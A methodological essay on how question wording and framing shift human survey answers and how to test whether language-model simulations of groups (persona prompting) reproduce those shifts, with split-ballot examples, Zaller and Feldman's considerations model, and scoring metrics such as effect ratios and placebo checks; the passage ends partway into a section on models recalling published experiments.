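# Question-wording and framing effects in language-model simulations of group opinion

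## Wording effects, framing effects and simulated groups

A wording effect is the difference in a group's answers between two versions of a question with the same intended meaning. Survey researchers have measured such differences since the 1940s. Psychologists study the related framing effect, which appears when a speaker describes the same outcomes in different terms or stresses different sides of an issue. Since 2022, some researchers have also used large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and repeat this to build a simulated group, a set of model answers meant to stand for the answers of a human population. A simulated group's answers can be close to poll results for one wording of a question, yet change quite differently from people's answers when the wording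 changes.

Questions about assisted dying show the wording effect in human respondents. In 2005 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about the subject in two ways. Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 51% favoured a law that would let doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured a law that would let them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Pew usually makes such comparisons with a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster writes two versions of a question and gives each one to a random half of the sample.

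Random assignment makes it possible to attribute a difference in answers to the wording. If Pew had asked one version in spring and the other in autumn, opinion might have moved in between. If it had let people choose a version, those who chose each one might have differed in religion or age. When a computer assigns people to the halves at random, the two groups differ only by chance, even in traits nobody measured. With about 500 people in each half and opinion evenly split, two identical questions would produce results within about six points of each other in 19 polls out of 20. A larger gap is hard to attribute to anything except the question.

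A seven-point gap would barely exceed that threshold if each half of the sample had 500 people. Gallup, another American pollster, found a much larger gap in May 2005, when 75% of 516 adults said yes to one version of an assisted-dying question and 58% of 489 adults said yes to another. A 17-point gap is too large to attribute to chance in samples of that size. But the two versions differ in several ways. In the version that more people supported, a doctor ends the patient's life "by some painless means" at the request of the patient and the family. The other version describes a patient in severe pain, mentions a request from the patient alone, and uses the words "commit suicide". Because respondents were randomly assigned, Gallup can attribute the gap to the overall difference between the questions, but not to any particular phrase.

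Split-ballot experiments test whether answers are consistent across versions of a question, but they usually don't show which version measured the opinion properly. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a researcher can in principle check an answer about hourly pay against a payslip, whereas an opinion has no outside record to check against. Neither of Pew's figures, 51% and 44%, can therefore be treated as the true level of support.

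### What can change in a question

The smallest wording change is to a verb, as in the textbook pair "forbid" and "not allow". Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, cites another pair from the start of the Gulf War, when a majority of Americans preferred "to use military force" but a majority also preferred not "to engage in combat".

A pollster can also keep the question the same and change the answer options. In one experiment from *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, Pew Research Center asked respondents whether Donald Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the nation's problems. Some respondents could choose only one or the other. Pew also offered the rest "both", and 54% of them chose it.

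Adding something before a question can also change people's responses, even when the question and its answer options stay the same. In a classic case that Druckman describes, 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters into the United States to send home the news as they saw it, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. The first question presumably made people think about fairness, and it's awkward to claim a right for one's own reporters and then refuse it to the other side's.

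Framing effects come in two kinds, and Druckman's paper is the usual reference for the distinction. An equivalence frame describes the same outcome in different but logically equivalent terms. For example, people may rate an economic programme more favourably when they hear that it will bring 95% employment than when they hear 5% unemployment. The most famous case is a choice between two programmes against a disease outbreak, with the results described as either lives saved or lives lost. An issue frame, which Druckman calls an emphasis frame, keeps the policy fixed and stresses a different consideration. People tend to support more government spending on the poor when the question presents it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presents it as a cause of higher taxes.

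These categories overlap. Druckman thinks question order belongs with issue frames, since the earlier question introduces a new consideration. He would count a change of verb as an equivalence frame only if the two wordings are logically equivalent, which is a harder condition to meet than it looks. In January 2003 Pew found 68% in favour of military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% in favour when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Pew presents this as a difference of wording, but a person could consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second. The same is true of Pew's finding that 60% of people see plenty of "jobs" in their area and 48% see plenty of "good jobs". Kalton and Schuman note that a close reading of two questions sometimes reveals a difference in content that explains the gap in answers, but that other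 gaps remain unexplained.

The second kind of case is a harder test for simulated groups. A model whose answers shift between the two Iraq questions may only be treating thousands of casualties as a drawback. If its answers also shifted between "forbid" and "not allow", it would be reproducing an effect that the content of the question doesn't explain.

### How a language model stands in for a group

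A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and changing the text changes those probabilities. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used these probabilities to simulate surveys in *Out of One, Many*, the paper that started persona-based simulation of opinion. They wrote the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, as short first-person backstories, or personas, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." After each persona they added the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, assigned to each candidate's name.

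The model's average probability of a 2016 vote for Trump was 0.432 across all personas, while the share among the human respondents was 0.477. When the researchers rounded each persona's probability to a single vote, 87% of those votes matched the ones the real people had reported. Agreement fell to 62% among pure independents, for whom party does not help the model predict the vote. Argyle and colleagues suggested that social scientists use simulated samples to pilot different question wordings before they pay for a human survey. None of the paper's three studies was a wording experiment, though, and the suggestion only works if simulated people react to wording roughly as real ones do.

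Later researchers have written personas in other ways. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, addressed ChatGPT in the second person ("You are a…"), filled in a real respondent's age, race, income, party, ideology and several other details, and told it to answer from that person's perspective. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson".

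Once the persona and the question are in place, there are two main ways to get an answer out. The first is to let the model write one, and to do so repeatedly, because the model picks each token partly at random and the answer can change from run to run. (A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is.) Bisbee and colleagues drew 30 sets of answers for each of 7,530 real respondents. The second way skips the sampling and reads the probabilities directly, as Argyle and colleagues did for the vote. Aher and colleagues give the arithmetic. If $s$ is the prompt and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the permitted answers, the simulated probability of answer $i$ is

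$$p_i = \frac{P(c_i \mid s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(c_j \mid s).$$

Suppose the model puts 0.45 on "yes", 0.30 on "no" and 0.25 on other text. Then $Z$, the total probability of "yes" and "no", is 0.75, and the simulated probability of "yes" is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. Aher and colleagues adjust their prompts until $Z$ is close to 1 and only then look at the result of the experiment, so that they aren't tempted to keep rewriting the prompt until they get the finding they hoped for.

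Both methods have drawbacks. *Survey Response Generation*, a 2025 comparison of such methods, notes that a model may open with a phrase like "My answer is", which makes the first-token probabilities a poor guide to its answer. Some researchers let the model reply freely and classify the reply afterwards. Others ask it to state a percentage for every option, which *QSTN* (2025), a software package for putting questionnaires to models, also supports. When asked for percentages, the model estimates how people answer instead of answering as one of them.

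The final step is aggregation. For $N$ personas, the share of the simulated group that gives answer $a$ is the average

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid \text{persona}_i, \text{question}).$$

Argyle and colleagues took their personas from a national survey because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. A model without personas therefore mixes viewpoints in the wrong proportions. With personas from a representative survey, the researcher supplies the right mix of people and relies on the model only for how each kind of person answers. To measure a wording effect, the researcher averages the personas' answers to each version of the question and subtracts one average from the other. The personas don't need to be split into random halves, because the same persona can answer both versions in separate runs, with nothing carried over from the first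 to the second.

Studies since then have found that simulated people vary too little. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated ratings of social groups had averages close to the human ones, but varied far less on some questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched 14,000 personas to European survey respondents. Differences between personas produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% in GPT-5-mini. Among the people themselves, differences between profiles accounted for 19%. Repeated runs of one persona added only 12% of the variation found among people with the same profile.

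If a model gives each persona the same answer almost every time, it could distort wording effects. Among humans, a seven-point effect may come from a small number of nearly undecided people changing their answers while everyone else's stay the same. In the simulation, a new wording will tend to change the answers of either everyone of a given type or no one of that type.

### Kinds of model, and questions without a persona

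This research uses three kinds of model. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has been trained only to continue text. A chat model, such as the ChatGPT that Bisbee and colleagues used, has been trained further to follow instructions and give replies that users like. A reasoning model has then also been trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how far the match with human data depends on researchers' choices, including the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, and the amount of demographic detail in the persona.

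Many experiments on wording don't use personas. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues gave nine models ordinary survey questions with lettered options, told them to reply with a letter, and collected 50 answers to each version. Because a model's 50 answers all come from one prompt, the spread among them reflects that model's randomness and has no particular connection to disagreement among people. It is also unclear whose opinions the answers represent. A base model's answers are some blend of the opinions of whoever wrote the training text, and a chat model's later training has shifted that blend. For example, when Bisbee and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as an "average" citizen, its answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans.

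An experiment without personas is still useful because it is cheap and can show whether a model reacts to a change of verb at all. But applying the result to a simulated group requires assuming that adding a persona leaves the model's reaction to wording roughly unchanged, even though a persona changes much else about the answers.

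## Why a faithful model of a group should change its answers with the wording

A poll on assisted dying counts the people who choose each answer to one particular question, which isn't the same as measuring what the group thinks about the subject in general. Pew's two questions on it drew 51% and 44%. It is therefore natural to write a group's opinion, as surveys measure it, as a function whose input is a question with its exact wording and answer options, and whose output is the share of the group that gives each answer. Let $f_G(q)$ stand for the answers of group $G$ to question $q$, and $f_M(q)$ for the answers of a group simulated by model $M$.

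*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same definition of the property that a simulated group needs, which it calls distributional pluralism. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reflect the different values people hold. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the population is. The definition applies to one prompt at a time, and a reworded question is a new prompt, so a model can satisfy the definition on one wording and fail it on another.

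If the simulated group matches the real one on wording A and also on wording B, subtraction gives

$$f_M(q_A) - f_M(q_B) = f_G(q_A) - f_G(q_B).$$

Suppose 70% of a group say yes to form A of a question and 50% say yes to form B, and a model gives the same figure, $x$, for both. Its errors, $|70 - x|$ and $|50 - x|$, add up to at least 20 points, so at least one of them is 10 points or more. The best single figure is 60, which misses each form by 10 points. A developer who had seen only the results for form A would presumably have fitted the model to 70, and it would then miss form B by 20 points. In general, if the wording changes the group's figure by $d$ points, a model that gives one figure for both forms must miss at least one of them by at least $d/2$ points.

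For Pew's seven-point effect, that error is only 3.5 points, less than the sampling error in a half-sample of 500 people. A researcher who wanted a rough level of support could accept that. But Argyle and colleagues suggested using simulated samples to pilot question wordings, and a model that returns the same figure for every draft of a question is useless for that, however small its error.

Small effects are also hard to get right by accident. If a simulation comes within four points of the human figure on each of Pew's wordings, the simulated effect could still be anything from 15 points in the right direction to one point in the wrong direction. Conversely, a model that answered 40% and 20% in the example above would have the difference exactly right but both levels wrong by 30 points. So researchers have to check the levels and the difference separately.

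By the same argument, a model's answers should not change with the wording where people's answers don't. Zaller (1990) tested whether changing the frame of a question changes the pattern of support in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, and found that it did in two of four issue areas. A model whose answers changed in all four would probably be wrong about the other two.

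### How people arrive at an answer

It's possible to accept the arithmetic and still think of a wording effect as interference, a distortion on top of an opinion that people hold whatever anyone asks them. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have no such opinion, or at least none as specific as a typical survey question. What they have is a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Three assumptions then turn considerations into answers:

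1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. They answer by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly determines which ones come to mind, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

One reason to take this seriously is that people's answers are unstable. When interviewers put the same two policy questions to the same Americans six months apart in 1980, only about half gave the same answer both times, and roughly 30% would have done so by chance. A 1987 pilot survey about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans gives more direct evidence. Just after answering, some respondents, chosen at random, described what had gone through their minds. The others had to discuss the main ideas in the question before they answered, and about three-quarters of them showed some sign of conflict on each issue. In the first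 interview, one teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

Among people who described their thoughts after answering, the balance of their remarks correlated with the answer at about 0.70. Part of that correlation may well come from people mentioning thoughts that justify the answer they just gave. When people described their thoughts before answering, the correlation was about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the drop to coding errors, but they don't claim that the correlations prove the thoughts caused the answers.

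A small calculation shows how wording could work on this account. Take someone with six considerations in favour of a proposal and four against, who answers on the basis of whichever one comes to mind. If $w_i(q)$ is how readily wording $q$ brings consideration $i$ to mind, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{for}} w_i(q)}{\sum_{i} w_i(q)}.$$

Suppose a respondent has six considerations in favour of a proposal and four against, and answers according to whichever one comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she says yes 60% of the time. If a second wording makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each supporting one, her chance of saying yes falls to 6/(6 + 8), or 43%, although she has learned nothing and changed none of her views. Someone with ten considerations in favour and none against says yes every time under either wording.

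So ambivalent people should change their answers the most. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study of question order by Roger Tourangeau and three co-authors that fits this prediction. People with mixed feelings about an issue that was very important to them shifted by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Other people didn't shift at all. This is a problem for simulated groups, because a typical persona lists age, party and income but not whether the person has mixed feelings.

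Psychologists divide the process more finely. In the version Zaller and Feldman summarise, a respondent decides what the issue is, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into an attitude, and maps the attitude onto the answer options. Wording can affect any of these four steps. The words "commit suicide" may change what people think a question about dying patients is about. A mention of severe pain may bring a relative's illness to mind and make it weigh more heavily. A harsh verb may make people hesitate to say yes even if their view is settled. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) set out a book-length theory of how people answer survey questions in *The psychology of survey response*.

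Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that this approach still generates useful research but neglects motivation and social influences. People may not try hard, and they may respond to the person who is asking. In 1986 a New York Times poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and a Washington Post poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. According to Zaller and Feldman, the Post had used black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. The input to $f_G$ therefore has to include who is asking and what they say before the question, which a prompt containing only the question leaves out.

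Some political scientists reject the idea that opinions are this fluid. Christopher Achen, whose view Zaller and Feldman were arguing against, held that people have stable attitudes and that vague questions cause most of the fluctuation in their answers. I don't think the case for matching both wordings depends on who is right.

 If a wording pushes reports of a stable attitude systematically up or down, a model of those reports has to include the push.

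### What one wording leaves open

A model can match a poll by frequency matching, which reproduces how often a group gives each answer without modelling why. It can also match the poll by reason modelling, which predicts the answers from the considerations that lead the group's members to them. It can be impossible to tell which of these a model is doing from its answers to a single wording.

In each of three imaginary groups, 64% of people say yes to wording A. As in the calculation above, each person answers from one consideration, and wording B makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind.

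| Make-up of the group | Yes to A | Yes to B | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% have only supporting considerations, 36% only opposing ones | 64% | 64% | 0 points |
| 40% have only supporting considerations, 20% only opposing ones, 40% are torn six to four | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Everyone is torn, sixteen to nine | 64% | 47% | 17 points |

The answers to wording A are compatible with an effect of any size from 0 to 17 points, so a model given only the 64% figure can't predict the answers to wording B. It would also need information about what people in the group weigh up and what the new wording would bring to mind. Testing a model on a changed wording therefore gives evidence about whether it models people's reasons, which a closer fit to wording A does not.

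Something similar happens outside surveys. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models on decisions that organisations make, and scores both the decisions and how closely a model's process follows the organisation's. In one domain, models with very different process scores reached similar accuracy in their decisions, so scoring the decisions alone would have missed the difference in process.

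A frequency matcher also passes this test if its training included the human results for both wordings, and a model might pass because its training text happened to contain the published experiment. A model could also learn a rule of thumb, such as fewer yeses whenever a question contains "forbid", and apply it to new questions without modelling reasons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training models on survey data to bring them closer to a population, but add that it is unclear how well this would generalise to new questions.

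A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the wording is new. A failure is easier to interpret, because it means the model is wrong about at least one of the two wordings. But it doesn't reveal the cause, since a model could represent the right considerations and still weight them badly.

### Should a simulation reproduce a mistake?

Many psychologists would call the shift in people's answers an error, at least when the two descriptions are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects* sets out the standard argument, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1986) held that any theory of rational choice must satisfy description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. On this view, a model that informs decisions on people's behalf should represent what they would think on reflection, and reproducing their framing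 effects would be like reproducing their arithmetic mistakes.

Predicting how a group will answer is a separate task from deciding whose values should count, and in what form. If a campaign wants to know what next month's poll will find, the model has to include the errors that wording causes, because the people polled will make them. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", and a simulation of a group should be descriptively accurate.

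The literature on pluralistic alignment makes a similar distinction. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and piloting surveys, and warn that a model with this property will repeat harmful opinions as often as the population expresses them. For giving advice, they describe Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one, and they expect this to encourage deliberation over spontaneous judgement. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach", while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that alignment should move from distributional to Overton pluralism. Someone could fully accept that argument as a view about how AI systems should respond to their users and still want a simulated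 survey to match the results of the real one.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state both how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. The second question is easy for a forecast, because success depends on how the people sampled will answer the pollster's question. For a decision made on people's behalf, whose judgments count is a political choice that polling data cannot settle.

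The objection also assumes that a considered view is available to replace the two answers. If 70% say yes to one form and 50% to the other, the considered figure might be either of these, or 60%, or something outside the range. Kalton and Schuman pointed out that there is no outside record, such as a payslip, to check an opinion against. Extra thought doesn't reliably reveal a considered view either. Zaller and Feldman expected people who had to stop and think before answering to give more stable answers a month later. Their answers were no more stable, and those of the less politically aware seemed to become less so. (The comparison is imperfect because only one version of the survey offered a "no interest" option.) Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had found in a series of experiments that asking people for the reasons behind their attitudes made their reported attitudes less reliable as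 predictors.

The objection does have force when a model is used to make the decision. If the model's choice depends on the frame, whoever writes the prompt can steer it by describing the deaths instead of the survivors. Tjuatja and colleagues, whose models answered without personas, note that insensitivity to such changes may be desirable for simulating a "bias-resistant" user, but not necessarily for simulating people in general.

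A decision-maker who wants to correct for framing still needs the figure for each wording. A gap between 70% and 50% means that at least 20% of the group would say yes to one form and not to the other. Zaller and Feldman recommend reading any poll as a balance of considerations rather than a count of fixed attitudes, and the size of the gap is a clue to how easily wording shifts that balance. If a model reports 60% for both forms, the decision-maker can't see the gap or tell that the figures have been corrected.

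### When the choice of frame is itself information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, question whether the shift is an error. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, but they can still convey different things. Logically equivalent descriptions are also information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Sher and McKenzie argue that responding differently to two descriptions can be called irrational only if they are information equivalent.

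People allocate more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read its failure rate. According to *Framing Effects*, speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a generally impressive team than that of a generally incompetent team with the same record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all teams are strong, and that speakers quote the success rate for 80% of strong teams and 40% of weak ones, and the failure rate otherwise. A listener who hears a success rate should put the chance that the team is strong at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A listener who hears a failure rate should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, so it makes sense to give more money to the team described by its success rate.

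Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same dispute over ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Alternatively, people may take "75% lean" to imply that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and sensibly rate this beef higher.

The response-function argument doesn't depend on people being irrational, so it still holds if the wording leaks information and the two versions don't mean quite the same thing. Whether the group's answers change through error or sensible inference, a faithful model's answers change with them. If anything, information leakage weakens the case for invariance, because a model that ignored the frame would discard information that a careful listener uses.

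The reason a model's answers shift with the wording affects what passing a framing test would show. A model trained on huge amounts of text could plausibly encode how speakers choose their words, and it might shift for that reason without reproducing any human weakness. An experiment could help separate shifts that come from inference about the speaker from those that come from pleasant associations. If respondents learn that the description was chosen by coin toss, it no longer carries information about the speaker's view. A shift that came from inference should then shrink, while one that came from pleasant associations should persist. The result might not be clean, since *Framing Effects* leaves open how flexibly listeners use this kind of information, and some might keep drawing the inference out of habit. A simulated group should match the human result in any case.

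The evidence for information leakage also covers only descriptions of a single attribute, such as a success rate or a fat content. *Framing Effects* leaves open whether the same reasoning applies to risky choices like the disease problem. Readers can usually tell from the wording alone whether two descriptions are logically equivalent, but to establish information equivalence, researchers have to study how people choose descriptions in ordinary communication.

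### When the attitude stays the same and the answer changes

A new wording can also change how people turn an attitude into one of the permitted answers, the last of the four steps, without changing the attitudes themselves. Suppose people's degrees of support, $a$, are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each person says yes when their support exceeds a threshold $t_q$ that depends on the wording. The share who say yes, $P(a > t_q)$, is 70% when the threshold is 3 and 50% when it is 5. Some of the evidence on "forbid" and "not allow" points to this kind of effect.

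Researchers compare a simulated group's answers with the answers in a poll, so a model with the right attitudes but the wrong thresholds would still get the poll wrong. Even for a researcher who cares about attitudes, a single figure for both forms is no more accurate than separate figures. In the example, 70% of people are above 3 and 50% are above 5. A figure of 60% corresponds to a threshold of 4, which neither question uses.

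The objection is more serious for the link with reason modelling. If "forbid" only raises people's threshold for saying yes, a model could pass a wording test by encoding that threshold, without representing why people support or oppose anything. An issue frame is a better test of reasons than a change of verb, because it stresses a particular consideration. Researchers could check which kind of change a new wording makes by asking people what went through their minds, as the 1987 survey did. People's remarks should differ between the two versions if the new wording brings up different considerations, but should be much the same if it only moves the threshold, even though the answers differ.

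## How to test a simulated group for wording effects

The researcher starts with two wordings of a question that a pollster has already compared in a split-ballot experiment. They need the exact text of both versions, the answer options in their original order, the number of people who answered each version, and how the pollster treated people who gave no answer. The researcher then writes one set of personas to match the human sample and has every persona answer both versions.

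The two prompts should differ only in the wording under test, but interview questions rarely work as prompts without other edits. When Suchecki and Florès put European Social Survey questions to models, they replaced instructions such as "Using this card..." with a list of the options and a request to pick exactly one. They also added "To what extent do you agree or disagree?" after each agree-disagree statement. Such edits do little harm to a wording test if they are identical in both versions. If only one version included the added question, the test would also measure that question's effect.

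Each version also needs its own conversation, because a persona that has just answered one version may give the same answer to the other. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated respondents built from a Baltimore survey. Each prompt included a real person's answers from 2025, and six of the questions that followed were word-for-word repeats from that year. Every simulated respondent with a valid earlier answer gave exactly the same answer again. If a researcher put both wordings in one conversation, similar copying could make the measured wording effect zero. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for simulated respondents, uses fresh requests for one of its experiments, but these leave out the preceding survey questions, which the people in the original experiment had read.

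### Scoring the difference

With $f_G$ and $f_M$ again standing for the shares of the real and the simulated group that say yes, the human and simulated wording effects are

$$D_H = f_G(q_A) - f_G(q_B), \qquad D_M = f_M(q_A) - f_M(q_B).$$

The simplest comparison is whether the two effects have the same sign. The effect ratio, $R = D_M / D_H$, also compares their sizes. It is 1 if the simulated group reacts as much as the human group, 0 if it doesn't react, and negative if it reacts in the opposite direction. The error, $D_M - D_H$, is the difference between the two effects in percentage points.

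Suppose 62% of 500 people say yes to wording A and 48% of another 500 say yes to wording B. The human effect is 14 points. If 70% of the simulated group says yes to A and 63% says yes to B, the simulated effect is 7 points in the same direction. The effect ratio is 7/14 = 0.5, and the error is 7 − 14 = −7 points.

The human effect is itself an estimate, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{500} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

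or 3.1 points. The 95% range for the true human effect therefore runs from about 8 to 20 points, and the effect ratio could be anything from 0.35 to about 0.9. The simulated group almost certainly reacts too little. With only 100 people per version, the human range would run from about 0 to 28 points, and the same simulation might be a perfect match. (This treats the simulated effect as exact. In practice it has an error of its own, which shrinks with more personas and more runs.) *Artificial Societies Benchmark* estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws participants at random within each version many times and recalculates the effect each time.

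A researcher can also check how well one half of the human sample predicts the other, by splitting the people who answered each version into two random groups of 250 and calculating the wording effect separately in each half. Each effect has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the two will differ by about 5 points on average by chance. If the true effect is 14 points, the simulated effect of 7 will miss a half-sample's effect by about 7 points on average. The other half of the human sample is therefore a better predictor than the simulation, which has room to improve. A model that missed by 5 points on average would predict half the people as well as the other half does. The split-half difference is a practical ceiling on accuracy, though a model can do slightly better because its prediction needn't contain sampling noise. A model that gave exactly 14 would miss by only 3.5 points on average.

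A random split captures chance variation within one survey, but not the difference that another year or another group of people would make. A human replication captures that difference. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with models, measures the share of variation in the original averages that a replication or a model accounts for, so a model can be compared with a replication as well as with a perfect score. On one text experiment, a replication with 35 people accounted for 86% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 48%. On another, the figures were 99% and 93%.

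The effect ratio becomes unreliable when the human effect is small. If a wording change shifts people's answers by 2 points, with a standard error of 3, and shifts the simulated group's answers by 6, the ratio is 3. The true human effect could easily be zero or negative, so the ratio means very little, and reporting the simulation's error of 4 points is more sensible. For a set of question pairs, dividing the average simulated effect by the average human effect is safer than averaging the individual ratios, because one tiny human effect can produce a ratio large enough to dominate that average.

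Questions with more than two answers need a slightly different measure, since a new wording can push people towards both ends of a scale and leave the average where it was. Pew once numbered the same seven-point ideology scale from 0 to 6 for some Western Europeans and from 1 to 7 for others. To compare models with this experiment, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* calculates the change in the share choosing each position $k$, written $d_{H,k}$ for people and $d_{M,k}$ for the simulation, and then takes

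$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left| d_{M,k} - d_{H,k} \right|.$$

The benchmark leaves out people who gave no answer, because the models always chose a number.

Correlation is a tempting summary for many pairs, but it can hide a large error. If the human effects are 2, 6 and 10 points and the simulated ones are 20, 60 and 100, the correlation is a perfect 1. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a platform that reruns published experiments on simulated participants, therefore use Lin's concordance coefficient, which lowers the correlation when the two sets of effects differ in scale. They score separately whether people and simulation agree that an effect exists at all. If $\pi_h$ is the probability of an effect given the human data and $\pi_a$ the probability given the simulated data, the basic score is

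$$\pi_h \pi_a + (1 - \pi_h)(1 - \pi_a).$$

When the human data are ambiguous and $\pi_h$ is 0.5, the score is 0.5 whatever the model does, so a weak human study has little effect on the model's score. This formula alone would count a strong effect in the opposite direction as agreement. Liu and colleagues avoid this by treating positive and negative effects as separate outcomes, which gives a reversal a score near zero.

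### Placebos, option order and paraphrases

A simulated effect can match the human one for reasons unrelated to the wording under test. For example, the model's answers may change whenever the text changes. To check, Tjuatja and colleagues paired their wording changes with placebo changes that should not affect human answers. These placebos introduced typing errors by replacing an occasional letter, swapping two letters inside each longer word, or scrambling all but the first and last letters of those words. They scored each placebo on the same answer options as the real change and expected an average shift of zero, but the answers of every model they tested shifted significantly on at least some placebos.

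In the invented example, suppose typing errors alone move the simulated group's answers by 6 points. A 7-point reaction to the real change is then barely larger than the reaction to typos. The average shift can also be misleading. If a placebo raises support by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average shift is zero, even though the model's answers are very unstable. I would therefore also measure the average size of the shifts, ignoring direction, and compare it with the differences between two runs of the same text.

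A placebo test depends on the assumption that people ignore the placebo change. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier research for this assumption and didn't collect human answers to their altered questions. They mention a case in which a similar assumption failed. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick had assumed that people, unlike models, couldn't do well when given irrelevant or misleading examples, but their later study of people showed otherwise. A pollster can check the assumption by giving the placebo version to a third random group of respondents.

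A model's lean towards one letter or position can look like a wording effect. Suppose a model picks option A 60% of the time, whatever the question. One version asks whether the government should permit something, the other asks whether it should ban it, and both list "yes" as A and "no" as B. Support for permitting it appears to be 60% on the "permit" version, where "yes" counts as support, and 40% on the "ban" version, where "no" does. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the lean towards A.

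Balancing the order removes this effect. The researcher runs each version with "yes" first and again with "no" first, then averages the results, which in this case gives 50% for both versions. Without balancing, a preference for one answer position or label can distort the score. For their questions about allowing and forbidding, Tjuatja and colleagues subtract the number of "a" answers to the reworded question from the number of "b" answers to the original, so a lean towards "a" would lower the score whatever the questions were about. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which option order and labels strongly affected models' survey answers. After the researchers adjusted for these effects, the answers were spread almost evenly over the options, which suggests that much of the apparent opinion was a preference for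 particular positions or labels.

People also have order preferences. If the original pollster used a fixed order, a balanced simulation doesn't match the poll's conditions. It makes sense to report results for both the original order and the balanced one, and to be suspicious of an effect that appears only in the original order.

Even a stable, balanced result may depend on one particular wording. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested 26 wordings of each rule of behaviour, which was stated in a sentence in each simulated person's profile. Every wording of a rule about maximising money moved the outcome in the predicted direction. For another rule, half the wordings moved it in the opposite direction, and the effects ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. A researcher who tried only one wording of that rule could have reported an effect in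 either direction.

These were rules in a profile, but the same remedy applies to survey questions. The researcher writes several paraphrases of the question, each in an A form and a B form, and keeps the tested difference the same. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the effects across $k$ wordings, including the original, the uncertainty of their average is $s/\sqrt{k}$. Suppose the original sentence gives the 7-point effect from the example, and three paraphrases give 3, 1 and −3 points. The average is 2 points with an uncertainty of 2.1, so the simulation shows little sign of a general reaction to the change. It could still be right about people, because the human sample answered only the original sentence and might also have reacted less to the others. But it would be rash to use this simulation to predict the effect of the same change in a new question.

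### Questions the model has not seen

A model may recall published experiments, especially for the wording pairs with the best human data, because many textbooks describe the split-ballot results on "forbid" and the lives-saved version of the outbreak problem.

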